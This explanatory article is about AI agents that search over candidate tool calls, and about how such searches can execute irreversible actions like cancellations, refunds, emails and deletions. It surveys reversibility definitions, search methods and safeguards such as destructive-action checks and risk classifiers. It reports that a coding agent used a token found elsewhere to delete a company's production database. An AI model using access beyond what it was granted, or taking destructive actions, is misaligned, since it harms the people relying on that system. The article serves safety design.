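# Search over AI agent actions that cannot be undone: simulating tool calls and choosing without executing them

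## What is a search over agent actions, and what makes an action irreversible?

An AI agent is a language model that operates other software through tool calls, which are structured requests that make a program outside the model do something, such as read a customer's record, delete a file or send a payment. Besides giving wrong answers, as a chatbot can, an agent may mistakenly empty a folder or charge somebody's card, even if it was only trying something out.

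Most agents run in a loop. The agent receives an observation, such as a message or the text of a web page. The model reasons about it and proposes a candidate action, which has not yet been executed. The surrounding program turns the proposal into a tool call, the outside software responds, and the response becomes the next observation. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) traces this loop of thought, action and observation to ReAct, an agent design from 2023. A trajectory is the sequence of actions and observations in one run.

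Let $s$ be the state of the environment, $o$ the agent's observation of it, and $a$ an action. The transition $T(s,a)$ is the state that results when the agent executes $a$ in $s$. The observation usually contains less information than the state. For example, *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the state of a website may include database entries that the agent never sees. The agent chooses $a$ based on $o$, but the consequences depend on $s$, so it can read a page correctly and still misjudge what a click will do.

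### Search as a tree

A plain agent chooses one action at each step, executes it in the real environment, and continues from the resulting state. A search considers several possible actions at each step. The usual picture is a tree in which the nodes are states, the edges are actions, and the root is the current state. A branch is one path down from the root.

The contents of a node vary between systems. In *PAC-CF* (2026), a node represents a partial trajectory, meaning the actions so far and the responses to them. In *TreeFlex* (2026), each node also stores the state of the environment, such as a snapshot of a code repository. The agent needs this stored state to return to an earlier point, because a transcript only records what happened.

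Three numbers limit the size of the tree. The branching factor $b$ is the number of candidate actions per node, the depth $d$ is the number of steps the search may look ahead, and the budget $c$ is the maximum number of states it may examine. A scorer, which many papers call a value function, rates the states, and the search uses these ratings to choose where to continue.

Koh and colleagues set $b=5$, $d=5$ and $c=20$ for agents that work on copies of popular websites. Their search keeps a queue of states that it has reached but not yet examined, and repeats these steps:

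1. Take the most promising state from the queue.
2. Have the scorer, itself a prompted language model, rate that state between 0 and 1 from the task instruction and the observations so far.
3. If the rating passes a threshold, or the search has used up its budget, stop and return to the best state found.
4. Otherwise, if the branch is still short enough, have the model propose $b$ actions, execute each of them, and put the resulting states in the queue.

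To try another branch, the agent must backtrack, which means returning to an earlier state. A complete tree five actions deep with five actions per node has 3,905 nodes below the root, so a budget of 20 nodes covers about half a percent of it. The result therefore depends almost entirely on which nodes the scorer ranks highest.

In a board game, a program can easily backtrack by resetting the board. Whether an agent can do the same with a shop's database depends on the changes its actions have made there.

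### What counts as undoing an action

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) divides the state of a web environment into temporary and persistent parts. Temporary state includes the scroll position, the elements on the page and the open tabs. Persistent state is whatever outlasts the agent's session, including data on the server, cookies, the browser's local storage, account balances and delivered messages. The search treats actions that affect only temporary state as safe and all others as potentially destructive.

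Planning theory offers a compact definition of reversibility. In STRIPS, a classical formalism for planning problems, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state from before it, as Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, recount. Write $p(s)$ for the persistent part of a state. An agent can exactly undo $a$ in $s$ if its own tools allow a sequence of actions $\pi$ such that

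$$p(T(T(s,a),\pi)) = p(s),$$

where $T(\cdot,\pi)$ means executing the whole sequence. An action is irreversible if the agent cannot remove its effects, or can remove them only at a cost that matters, such as a fee or a missed delivery date. How large a cost has to be before it matters is a judgement for whoever bears it.

Whether an action is irreversible depends on the starting state and on the tools of the particular agent. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for exact restoration. First, there must be a full record of the earlier state. Second, the agent, or the account it acts under, must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. Third, no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log meets the first requirement but may meet neither of the others.

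The condition about outsiders fits the equation only if $p(s)$ includes what people know. It should include this, because no sequence of tool calls can make a reader forget what they have read.

The equation can also miss damage to other people's work. Suppose an agent creates a database table and a colleague adds a row to it. If the agent then deletes the table, the database returns to its starting state, but the colleague's row is lost. Under the equation, this is a perfect undo. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced the problem in SQLite, a small database system. They argue that a test of recovery should check both that the mistaken effect is gone and that later legitimate changes survive. In other words, recovery should produce the state that would have held if the agent had never acted.

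### Four degrees

In the best case, a second action exactly undoes the first. Zhai and colleagues give the examples of setting and unsetting a flag, or creating and deleting a file. Exact undo is rarer than tool names suggest. Kang and colleagues wrote down which tool would reverse each booking tool of a simulated airline, and found no exact pair. For example, rebooking after a cancellation produces a new reservation number. Similarly, in SQLite, creating a table with an automatic counter and then deleting it leaves behind an empty internal table, though this is harmless in most settings.

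Other actions can be undone only for a limited time. A Gmail user can retract a message within 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*, and the University of Michigan warns its staff and students in *Recall an Email with Undo Send* that there is no other way to recall one. In other cases, an action can be undone only until some event occurs. In the simulated shop of *τ-bench* (2024), a test for customer-service agents, the agent can cancel an order only while its status is "pending". A search can take longer than these limits allow. If an agent sends a message and then spends a minute on other branches, even Gmail's longest window will have closed before the search discards that action and needs to undo it.

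An action is compensable if it has no exact undo but a later action can offset it, as when a traveller cancels a booked ticket for a fee. Waghmare and Sufi require that the cost of the compensating action be bounded and knowable in advance, and that the person responsible accept the result as equivalent. Compensation always leaves part of the original action's effect in place. For example, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, the payment company does not return its processing fee for the original charge when a shop refunds a payment.

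Finally, there are actions that nobody can undo, typically because information or money has reached someone else. Destroying the only copy of some data is also irreversible.

Researchers disagree about whether sending an email is irreversible. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, since the sender can follow up with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message. Each classification fits some emails, because a correction repairs a wrong delivery date but not the leak of an address. The stricter classification seems the safer default for an agent that sends messages as part of a search, because the agent would otherwise have to know before sending an email whether a correction could fix a mistake in it.

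Irreversible tools are common, if the available labels are right. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a register of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software. They labelled 333 of the tools as having no effect on outside state, and 115 of the remaining 203 as irreversible. These labels are draft judgements made with AI assistance. When Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, also with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the register, and 67 were more severe. Part of the difference came from assumptions about who might be watching and who could carry out the recovery.

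### The same call in different circumstances

Some of that disagreement is unavoidable, because a tool's degree of reversibility is not fixed. Dihan and colleagues list open browser tabs under temporary state, but when Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened tabs that held unsaved drafts, some of the text was lost. In the versions tested, Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain input box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in a rich editor, which allows formatted text.

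In Git, the version-control system that programmers use, an agent can normally undo a commit with a soft reset. If the commit concluded a merge of two lines of work, the reset restores the files but not the record that a merge was in progress. Whether a payment can be undone depends on timing. A Stripe merchant can cancel a payment for free before it completes, but can only refund it afterwards. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, doesn't let a merchant cancel an order while it has an outstanding shipment that the merchant can no longer stop.

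A list of dangerous tool names is not enough to identify irreversible actions, because how reversible a call is depends on its arguments, the current state, and the agent's permissions.

### The duplicate order

An invented example illustrates the degrees of irreversibility. A customer writes to an online shop's support agent that she was charged twice, for orders 1182 and 1183. Order 1183 is a gift going to another address, but it looks like a duplicate because her order list shows the same item under both numbers. Only the full order record, which the agent can open with `get_order`, contains the gift's address.

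| Tool | What it changes | What could undo it | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | Nothing; it reads a record | Nothing to undo | No effect |
| `hold_order` | Keeps an order from going to packing | Releasing the hold | Exactly undoable |
| `cancel_order` | The status of the order | Reinstating the order before packing | Undoable for a limited time |
| `issue_refund` | The balances of shop and customer | A new charge, if the customer agrees | Only compensable |
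| `send_email` | What the customer knows | Nothing; a correction may offset an error | Not undoable |

Each row depends on assumptions. For example, the agent can completely undo a hold only by releasing it before the packing run. After that, the parcel leaves late.

The row for `cancel_order` depends on how the shop divides operations among its tools. In *τ-bench* and its successor *τ²-Bench* (2025), cancelling an order also triggers a refund, which is immediate if it goes to a gift card and otherwise takes 5 to 7 business days. That may be why Kang and colleagues, who tested their safeguard on *τ²-Bench*, treat cancelling a pending order as an effect on the outside world, for which they allow no undo. In the invented shop, cancelling moves no money because a separate tool handles refunds.

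Whether a refund can be undone depends on the payment company and the interface used. Stripe allows some card refunds to be canceled for a short period, but only from its Dashboard, the web page where a merchant's staff log in, so an agent that works through the programming interface cannot cancel them. After that period, Stripe's *Canceling a refund* instructs the merchant to create a new charge for the same amount. Checkout.com, another payment company, does not allow cancellation, according to *Can a refund be canceled or voided?*, but it may be able to reverse a refund on request. A new charge compensates for the refund only if the customer pays it.

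In this case, one branch of the search cancels order 1183, refunds it and emails an apology. Another first opens both order records, finds the second address, and asks the customer about the gift. Based only on the message and the order list, the first branch looks like a complete solution. Running it would not expose the mistake either. The shop's software would report a cancelled order, a successful refund and a delivered email, and a scorer that sees only those observations would likely rate the branch highly. The missing fact is in $s$ but not in $o$, and `get_order` is the only tool that reveals it.

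If the search ranks the two branches correctly, it can drop the losing one from the agent's memory because, as Zhai and colleagues note, an agent's context is text that a program can always cut back to an earlier point. But this does not restore the shop's records, the customer's bank balance or her inbox. As Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) write in *Task-State Governance*, "A checkpoint is not time travel." *Planarian* (2026), which deals with how agents manage the state of the machines they work on, requires exploration to keep the side effects of old plans from affecting what the agent does next.

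Search improves results by trying alternatives, since each one adds a chance of finding a better branch. If trying an action means executing it, each alternative also adds a chance of doing damage. A good scorer does not help, because it rates a state only after the agent has reached it. For example, a search that runs both branches in the shop's live system may well choose the one that begins with `get_order`, but by then it has already cancelled the gift, paid out the refund and sent the apology. The agent could instead work on a copy of the system or consult a world model, which *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as a model that predicts the next state from a state and a candidate action.

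## What happens when a search executes the branches it explores?

A live search executes its candidate actions in the real environment, where their effects matter. Its methods come from benchmarks, where researchers host copies of websites and can reset them to a known state, so an unwanted order does no harm.

### Best-first search by reset and replay

Koh and colleagues use a queue-based method called best-first search. Its effects on the environment depend on how it ranks states and how it returns to them.

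The scorer is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It reads the task and the latest screenshots, and judges whether the agent has succeeded, is on the right track, or has failed. The program converts these verdicts to 1, 0.5 and 0, and averages 20 of them. For example, eight verdicts of success, six of "on track" and six of failure give a score of 0.55.

The program samples 20 responses from the agent's model and selects the five most common actions to execute from a state. The five resulting states enter the queue with the same priority because each takes the score of the state before it. The program does this because scoring each new state immediately would require more backtracking.

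The program stores each state as the list of actions that led to it from the task's starting page, which is often the site's homepage. To backtrack to a state, it resets the environment and executes that state's whole list again. Koh and colleagues chose this over the browser's back button, which can lose the scroll position and any text already typed into a form. When the search stops, the program goes to the best state it found, and the next search starts from there.

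Replay works only if the same actions always lead to the same state. Koh and colleagues assume this by treating the transition $T(s,a)$ as deterministic.

The search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks on copies of three websites, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 tasks of WebArena. The search agent could take only five actions per task. A GPT-4o agent without search scored 19.8% on VisualWebArena even when it could take 30.

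Larger searches succeeded more often. On 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks, the success rate was 24.5% without search, 32.0% with a budget of five states and 37.0% with a budget of 20. Five states were enough for 60% of the gain from 20, which matters outside a benchmark, where every additional state means more executed actions.

The absolute figures are now mainly of historical interest. Koh and colleagues list an agent that reached 45.7% on WebArena without tree search, though they consider such improvements compatible with search.

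In *EXACT*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) improved on the previous best VisualWebArena results by 6% to 30% in relative terms, using a different search algorithm and a debate between models to score states. They then trained GPT-4o on records of these searches, with exploring and backtracking written out as steps of one trajectory. The trained model kept 87% of the search's performance at 2.7 times lower cost, without a separate search program. However, an operator may find it harder to tell which actions are trials, because the model produces trials and final choices in a single sequence.

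In *TreeFlex*, too, the model chooses which saved state to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there. The system solved 54.9% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 43.3% for a rival system trained from the same model, but it took 29 minutes per attempt instead of 6. Backtracking is easy here because the system stores snapshots of the code. The other test used research questions over a fixed collection of documents, where reading changes nothing.

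### Monte Carlo tree search has the same requirement

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduces LATS, a system based on Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in programs that play Go. LATS repeatedly selects a state, executes several actions from it, scores the results, and continues along the best-scoring path until the attempt ends. It then updates the value of every state on that path with the outcome. After a failure, the model writes a short analysis of what went wrong, which it reads in later attempts.

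LATS selects the state $s$ with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{UCT}(s) = V(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N(s)}},$$

where $V(s)$ is the average outcome of attempts through $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$, and $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the state before it. The weight $w$, which Zhou and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly the search favours states it has rarely visited.

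Suppose that a search in the invented shop has visited the state after `get_order` eight times, with an average of 0.7, and the state after `cancel_order` twice, with an average of 0.4. The formula gives about 1.24 for the first state and 1.47 for the second. The search returns to the cancellation despite its lower average, because two visits are little evidence. This is a sensible way to avoid missing a good move in a board game, but in a live shop it means deliberately taking more actions on a branch that looks bad.

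Zhou and colleagues tested LATS on WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million products. Each attempt ends when the agent buys something, and only then does it receive a score for how well the product matches the request. LATS raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 28% to 38%, with up to 30 attempts per task. In a real store, the same procedure could place up to 30 orders to fulfil one request.

Monte Carlo tree search normally needs a way to undo earlier steps. In the first version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues argued that language models avoid this problem because a program can return to any step by pasting in the earlier text. In the 2024 conference version, they claim this only for "many" language-model tasks and list the ability to revert to earlier states as an assumption that may not hold everywhere. The narrower claim is right, because pasting in text is enough when an agent is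 looking up Wikipedia articles but does not reverse a purchase.

*ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which studies household robots in simulation, calls such reversals "rarely feasible in real-world scenarios", partly because a robot cannot unslice an apple. Its system divides the task into subgoals and, when one attempt fails, can try an alternative from wherever that attempt ended. This avoids backtracking, but the alternative has to work despite whatever the failed attempt changed.

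### What goes wrong without a reset

Suppose the search for the duplicate order runs in the shop's live system, where one branch cancels the gift immediately and another checks the order records first.

**Discarded branches leave effects behind.** If the search tries the cancellation first, the gift stays cancelled after the search moves to another branch. This also distorts the comparison between the branches. When the model opens order 1183 in the other branch, the order is already cancelled and refunded. The model may conclude that someone has dealt with the complaint and that it doesn't need to ask the customer anything. The scorer then rates this branch on a state that the branch would not have produced on its own.

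**Replay repeats effects.** Suppose the search compares three versions of the apology that follows the cancellation and refund. The program executes the cancellation and refund once for each version. If the shop's software accepts repeated refunds, the customer receives three. If it rejects them, the replay ends in an error and the search never reaches the state it was supposed to score. The actions at the start of a branch run most often, because the program repeats them for every state it visits further down. The winning branch can also take effect twice, since the program may have to replay it to return to the best state. The customer would then receive the same question about her gift twice.

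**The search may be unable to return to an earlier state.** The packing run may begin while the search is examining other branches. `hold_order` can then no longer stop the parcel, as it could have when the search started, and executing a stored list of actions won't restore that earlier state. The customer may also read the apology and reply, or a colleague may change the order. A slower search leaves more time for such changes, and Koh and colleagues estimate that theirs could need up to 20 times as many model calls as an agent without search.

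These problems need different solutions. A program that records which calls it has already made can avoid issuing a second refund, but it doesn't reverse the first. A tool that reinstates cancelled orders helps only if the search uses it before the orders are packed.

### Why running whole trajectories is worse

A simpler way to search is to let the agent attempt the entire task several times, score the finished attempts and keep the best. When Koh and colleagues tested this with the same scorer, the success rate levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts, below the 32.0% that tree search reached with a budget of five states.

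The method is also more dangerous, because the agent has to finish each attempt before it can be scored. Many tasks end with their most important action, such as placing an order, paying a refund or sending an email. A tree search may abandon a branch before that point if an earlier page looks wrong. With whole trajectories, five attempts at the duplicate order could produce five sets of cancellations, refunds and emails, and choosing the best attempt would not undo the other four.

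### How the risk grows with the number of actions

Let $q$ be the probability that an executed action is both irreversible and unwanted. If the actions are independent, the probability of at least one such action among $n$ is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

For illustration, take $q=0.02$. The probability is 18% after 10 actions and 87% after 100.

In the pseudocode of Koh and colleagues, a search that uses its full budget can execute up to 95 new actions, not counting replays. It executes up to five from each of the first 19 states and none from the last, where it stops. If 2% of actions are irreversible and unwanted, the full search has an 85% risk of executing at least one, compared with about 10% for an agent that executes five actions without search. To keep the full search's risk below 1%, fewer than about one action in 9,500 could be irreversible and unwanted.

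The 2% error rate is an assumption, and the true rate will depend on the task. A search that mostly scrolls and reads pages will have a much lower rate than one that handles refunds. It is also unrealistic to treat the errors as independent. If the model has mistaken the gift for a duplicate, several of its five proposals will probably share the mistake. For the same average error rate, shared mistakes make a search more likely to do no damage, but a search that does cause damage will tend to do so several times.

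### The PocketOS deletion

A single action can do serious damage. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the database in nine seconds with one call to the cloud provider Railway. PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

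The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* recounts what the company's founder, Jer Crane, described in a post on X. The agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task, found an access token stored elsewhere, and used it to run the deletion, with no confirmation prompt to stop it. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", meaning that written instructions to a model cannot replace technical limits on what it can do.

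In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab explains that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. A person who deleted the same storage volume on Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to cancel, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. It also made the backups look unavailable. Neither the agent nor its user could undo the deletion, but Railway later recovered all the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

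These accounts describe an agent that made a direct call, and none mentions a search over branches, so the incident is not evidence of how often searches cause damage. But a search that executes its candidates could have done the same damage if this deletion had been one of five options, because it would have run the call before its scorer could reject the result.

### The remedies that Koh and colleagues propose

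Koh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in real use would have to restrict its search to non-destructive actions. They give placing an order as an example of an action that is hard to undo. They suggest several remedies but do not test them.

One way to keep a search from causing effects that cannot be undone is to use it only where a program can always undo or reset the agent's work, such as in programming or Excel. Another is to train a world model and run the search on its predictions.

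They also suggest building a constraint into the scorer, which can stop the search at a checkout page because the danger is visible before the agent places the order. The constraint offers less protection in the duplicate-order case, where the agent can cancel the gift directly from an ordinary order list.

Developers can write rules that put certain pages off limits on websites they know well. On other websites, a classifier could predict which actions are destructive and prevent the search from exploring them. But some tasks require a destructive action. For example, if order 1183 were a duplicate, the agent would have to cancel it. A search that only blocks destructive actions cannot finish these tasks, so it also needs a way to postpone those actions until it has chosen a branch.

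## Can a search recognise irreversible actions and hold them back?

A search can postpone an irreversible action only if it recognises the action before running it. WebOperator, a web agent by Dihan and colleagues, tries to recognise such actions with a few simple rules. Like the search of Koh and colleagues, it takes the most promising entry from a queue first. But its queue contains actions it has not yet executed, and a language model rates each one in advance. A promising but dangerous action can therefore wait while the search explores safer ones.

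### How WebOperator postpones destructive actions

WebOperator uses two checks to find destructive actions, meaning those that change persistent state.

The button check runs before execution. It flags clicks only on buttons, and it also flags pressing Enter in a form field, because this often submits the form. It exempts disabled buttons, buttons that open a pop-up, and buttons with labels such as "back", "search", "refresh" or "export". If the user is not logged in, it flags nothing.

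The request check runs after the action executes and examines the requests the browser sent to the website. It counts GET requests as harmless because they normally only retrieve data. It treats POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests as confirmation that the action was destructive, because they normally create, change or remove data.

At each step, the model proposes up to three actions, which join a queue with room for four. The search normally executes safe actions first and leaves flagged ones until no safe ones remain. If the queue overflows, the search drops all flagged actions except the one with the highest rating.

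After a destructive action runs, WebOperator empties the queue, marks every earlier state as invalid, and makes the current state the new root. This keeps the search from returning to states that may no longer exist, but it doesn't undo the action.

In the duplicate-order case, postponing the cancellation would probably prevent the mistake. The agent could open both order records through links while the click on "Cancel order" waits in the queue, and it would see the second address before cancelling anything. However, in the published pseudocode, the search executes the next action in line, even a destructive one, when the queue exceeds its limit or holds more than one flagged action. If the model proposes both cancelling and refunding order 1183, and rates the cancellation highest, the search could cancel the gift order before it opens the records.

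WebOperator also changes how the search backtracks. In a parallel browser tab, it loads the nearest checkpoint, which is a page that has its own address and looks the same after a refresh. It then replays only the remaining steps, such as scrolling and filling in fields, instead of resetting the website and replaying everything. Before each step, it compares the element it is about to use, and the part of the page around it, with a snapshot from the first visit. If they differ, it closes the tab and chooses another action. If every step matches, the new tab replaces the old one.

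A parallel tab protects only temporary state. WebOperator tests web addresses in tabs that share the same logged-in session, and its backtracking tabs presumably share it too. If a replayed step changes data on the server, closing the tab does not undo the change. Dihan and colleagues call this backtracking a reliable backup for when the destructive-action checks fail, which seems too optimistic. The comparison can stop a replay when the page has visibly changed, but if the page looks the same, it cannot stop a refund that the checks missed from going through twice.

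### Results on WebArena

WebOperator solved 54.6% of WebArena's tasks with GPT-4o, while the search of Koh and colleagues solved 19.2% with the same model. Most of this difference probably has little to do with search. Dihan and colleagues added the parts of their system one at a time on a subset of 155 tasks, and the agent they started with, which proposes one action per step, already solved almost half of them.

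| Version of the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One action per step, no search | 47.74% |
| With better and more varied proposals | 54.84% |
| With naive tree search added | 51.61% |
| With destruction handling and checkpoints added | 51.61% |
| With the rules for choosing the next action added | 58.71% |
| With backtracks tested in a parallel tab (full system) | 60.00% |

Naive tree search solved five fewer tasks than the same agent without it. In *WebRollback*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop on live websites. On 100 tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 38.5% of the time without search and 32.8% with best-first search. They argue that the search often abandons a good path because a halfway state shows little sign of success yet, so destructive actions may not be why naive tree search did worse. When the model decided when and how far to go back, success rose to 43.5% with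 half as many switches between states. Their system returns to earlier pages by URL and has no check for irreversible actions. They acknowledge that payments and emails need special handling.

Dihan and colleagues added destruction handling and checkpoints at the same time, and the total number of tasks solved did not change. The agent solved four more tasks on the forum site and four fewer on the map site. The map site is read-only, so the losses there must come from the checkpoints, false alarms or chance.

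The largest gain, 11 tasks, came from adding the rules for choosing the next action. These rules postpone flagged actions but also determine when the search stops, and the ablation does not separate the two effects. Testing backtracks in a parallel tab added two tasks, too few to distinguish from chance.

All of these figures measure task success. WebArena's evaluation programs check whether the agent reached the intended result, so a search may pass even if it also changed something else. To find out whether WebOperator prevents damage, researchers would have to count the unwanted changes that remain after each task, with and without WebOperator's checks.

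The closest available figure is that the request check confirmed only about 37% of the actions the button check flagged. Dihan and colleagues accept this imprecision because they wanted a fast check. The figure does not show how many destructive actions the button check missed, and it is only as accurate as the request check.

### Hard cases for the two checks

Both checks rely on web design conventions that websites do not always follow. The table applies WebOperator's published rules to four invented cases.

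| Case | Button check | Request check |
|---|---|---|
| A link cancels an order through a GET request | Safe | Safe |
| A "Find orders" button searches through a POST request | Destructive | Destructive |
| A form saves its contents while the agent types | Safe | Destructive, if the check sees the request |
| A "Hold order" button also makes the shop email the customer | Destructive | Destructive |

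The link is the most dangerous case because both checks miss it. The search would keep its old root and might follow the link again while backtracking. It could even cancel the order without selecting that action, because when the model proposes going to an address, WebOperator may first load it in a new tab to see whether it is valid. WebOperator also has to check whether a page survives a refresh before using it as a checkpoint, and refreshing sends the GET request again.

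The "Find orders" button is harmless, but the search postpones it and, after running it, discards every other branch. Such false alarms may be common on modern websites. For example, GraphQL, a widely used query language for web services, usually sends reads as POST requests too.

The autosaving form has already overwritten the stored text by the time the request check detects the save. Many forms wait a few seconds before saving, so the request might arrive during the agent's next action, and the check would then attribute it to the wrong action. If the check misses the request, the search may later retype the old text while backtracking and save it again.

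Both checks recognise the "Hold order" button, but WebOperator can detect only that something has changed, not that a customer has been told about it. The shop's server emails the customer, and the browser handles only the request for the hold. A search that allowed holds because the agent can release them would not account for the email.

The request check cannot prevent the action it confirms in any of these cases, because the server has already received the request. A browser-automation program could instead pause each request before it leaves the browser, when its HTTP method is already known. This would stop the autosave and the hold in time, but the GET link would still get through.

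### Trained risk classifiers

A model can also learn to judge risk from labelled examples. For *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 real websites as SAFE, LOW or HIGH. SAFE actions, such as opening a page or typing a review without submitting it, have only trivial effects. LOW actions, such as adding an item to a cart, have minor, reversible consequences for the user alone. HIGH actions, such as sending an email, deleting an account or scheduling a test drive, have significant or irreversible consequences, or may affect other people.

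These labels differ from WebOperator's categories. Adding an item to a cart is LOW risk to the user, but it changes persistent state, so it can distort another branch of a search. A search needs to account for both whether an action could harm someone and whether it makes backtracking unreliable.

Without special training, language models missed many HIGH actions. GPT-4o recognised between 24% and 55% of them, depending on the test and whether it received a screenshot or a text version of the page. Models that reason at length, such as OpenAI's o3, were more accurate overall but tended to miss more HIGH actions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

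Zheng and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that reads screenshots, on part of their data and tested it on actions it had not seen.

| Test | HIGH actions recognised before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New actions, mostly on familiar websites | 20.2% | 83.2% |
| New websites in familiar fields | 21.1% | 90.2% |
| Rarely visited websites | 14.0% | 86.0% |
| New fields (social media and entertainment) | 22.3% | 66.8% |

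Training helped a lot, but the classifier still missed about one in ten HIGH actions on new websites and one in three in new fields. Zheng and colleagues consider even a 95% detection rate too low for financial or legal commitments, because one in 20 risky actions would still get through.

A classifier can also raise its recognition rate by labelling more actions HIGH. In one input format, the smaller GPT-4o-mini recognised 64% to 80% of HIGH actions, well above GPT-4o, but correctly labelled only 7% to 22% of LOW actions. It probably called many of them HIGH. The recognition rates in the table don't measure how often the trained classifier would interrupt an agent unnecessarily.

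Zheng and colleagues' classifiers raised such false alarms for intermediate steps of a passport application and for a "Checkout" button, which they labelled as HIGH although clicking it did not necessarily place an order. A button's label is weak evidence of what clicking it will do. Zheng and colleagues suggest that better world models could help by predicting the result of the click.

### Labels from tool authors

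Agents that call tools directly, instead of clicking through web pages, can use information from the people who wrote the tools. Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol has let authors attach four optional hints:

- `readOnlyHint` means that the tool does not modify its environment.
- `destructiveHint` means that its changes may be destructive, as opposed to merely adding something.
- `idempotentHint` means that a program can safely repeat the call with the same arguments.
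- `openWorldHint` means that the tool interacts with outside entities.

According to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), a client should assume by default that a tool without hints can write, destroy data, cause further effects when repeated, and reach the outside world. Many servers provide no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

None of the hints means "irreversible". The maintainers advise tool authors to set `destructiveHint` to false for operations that only add something. A tool that sends email only adds a message, so its author could reasonably label it non-destructive, even though nobody can take the email back. Moving a file to the trash may be destructive but easy to reverse. A March 2026 blog post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) proposed a separate `reversibleHint` for this reason.

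The idempotent hint is useful for replay because a search can repeat an idempotent deletion without further damage, but the first call still deletes the data.

The hints also apply to a whole tool, but whether a call is dangerous often depends on its arguments. The specification's examples include `execute_sql`, which runs any database query it receives, so it can read a table or delete it. A careful tool author would have to label it destructive, and a search that relied on this label would then postpone every read. A working group on the hints is considering whether clients should be able to evaluate some of them when the tool is called.

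The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), in its July 28, 2026 revision, requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A dishonest server operator could label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Hints can also be wrong by mistake, as the conflicting tool ratings in Waghmare and Sufi's register suggest.

A search can still use hints from unknown servers to become more careful. If a server labels a tool destructive, the search loses little by postponing the call, and a dishonest server has little reason to exaggerate the danger. The search needs to trust the server only when a hint labels a tool safe. For firm guarantees, the Model Context Protocol maintainers recommend technical controls such as sandboxing, because a hint cannot stop a tool from doing anything.

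### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

Let $p$ be the probability that an action would cause unwanted, irreversible damage, $M$ the cost of that damage, and $F$ the cost of holding the action back unnecessarily. Holding it back is worthwhile if $pM > (1-p)F$, or

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If the damage is 500 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the search should postpone any action with a risk above about 0.2%. By this standard, the button check's 37% is reasonable. If only one in 20 of the confirmed actions would have been a mistake, the check would postpone about 53 actions unnecessarily for each mistake it caught. That is still worthwhile if a short delay keeps somebody's gift from being cancelled.

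A false alarm can do more harm than delaying an action. WebOperator keeps only one flagged action when its queue overflows, so a false alarm can permanently remove a harmless option. A false alarm from the request check discards all the other branches. If each alarm requires a person's approval, false alarms take up that person's time and attention.

A classifier's misses add up over a long search. In the earlier example, 2% of actions were irreversible and unwanted, and a full search of 95 actions had an 85% risk of executing at least one. If a classifier recognises 90.2% of these actions, as WebGuard's did for HIGH actions on new websites, and the search never executes flagged actions, the risk falls to about 17%. At the 66.8% recognised in new fields, the risk is 47%. The classifier would have to recognise about 99.5% to bring the risk below 1%. Like the earlier figures, these assume that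 errors are independent.

Given these numbers, an operator might prefer to ban irreversible actions altogether. GitHub's Model Context Protocol server has a similar option, a read-only mode that about 17% of its users enable. Read-only mode suits an agent that only gathers information, but even a small WebArena task such as setting a user's GitLab status requires a change. A ban also needs a detector, and is only as accurate as that detector. If WebOperator banned every action that its button check flags, the request check would classify about 63% of the blocked actions as harmless.

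Doing nothing can also be unsafe. If order 1183 were a duplicate, a ban on all changes would stop the agent from placing even a reversible hold, and the parcel would leave with the next packing run.

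## Which actions can be tried on a copy or undone afterwards?

A search that postpones or bans an action doesn't reveal what the action would have done. To find out, a program can execute the action in a sandbox, a separate working copy of the environment, and delete the copy afterwards. If the environment can't be copied, the program may be able to hold back the action's outside effects until the search has chosen a branch, or execute the action for real and then undo it. All three methods run the actual software instead of relying on a model's prediction, but each works for only some of the things an agent can change.

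### Copies of files and machines

Files are the easiest thing to copy. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, describe BranchFS, a file system that gives each branch of a search its own view of a folder. It uses copy-on-write, so it copies a file only when a branch first changes it. If a branch deletes a file, BranchFS stores a marker that hides the original from that branch. To discard a branch, it deletes the changed files and markers. To commit a branch, it applies the deletions to the parent folder and then copies the changed files there.

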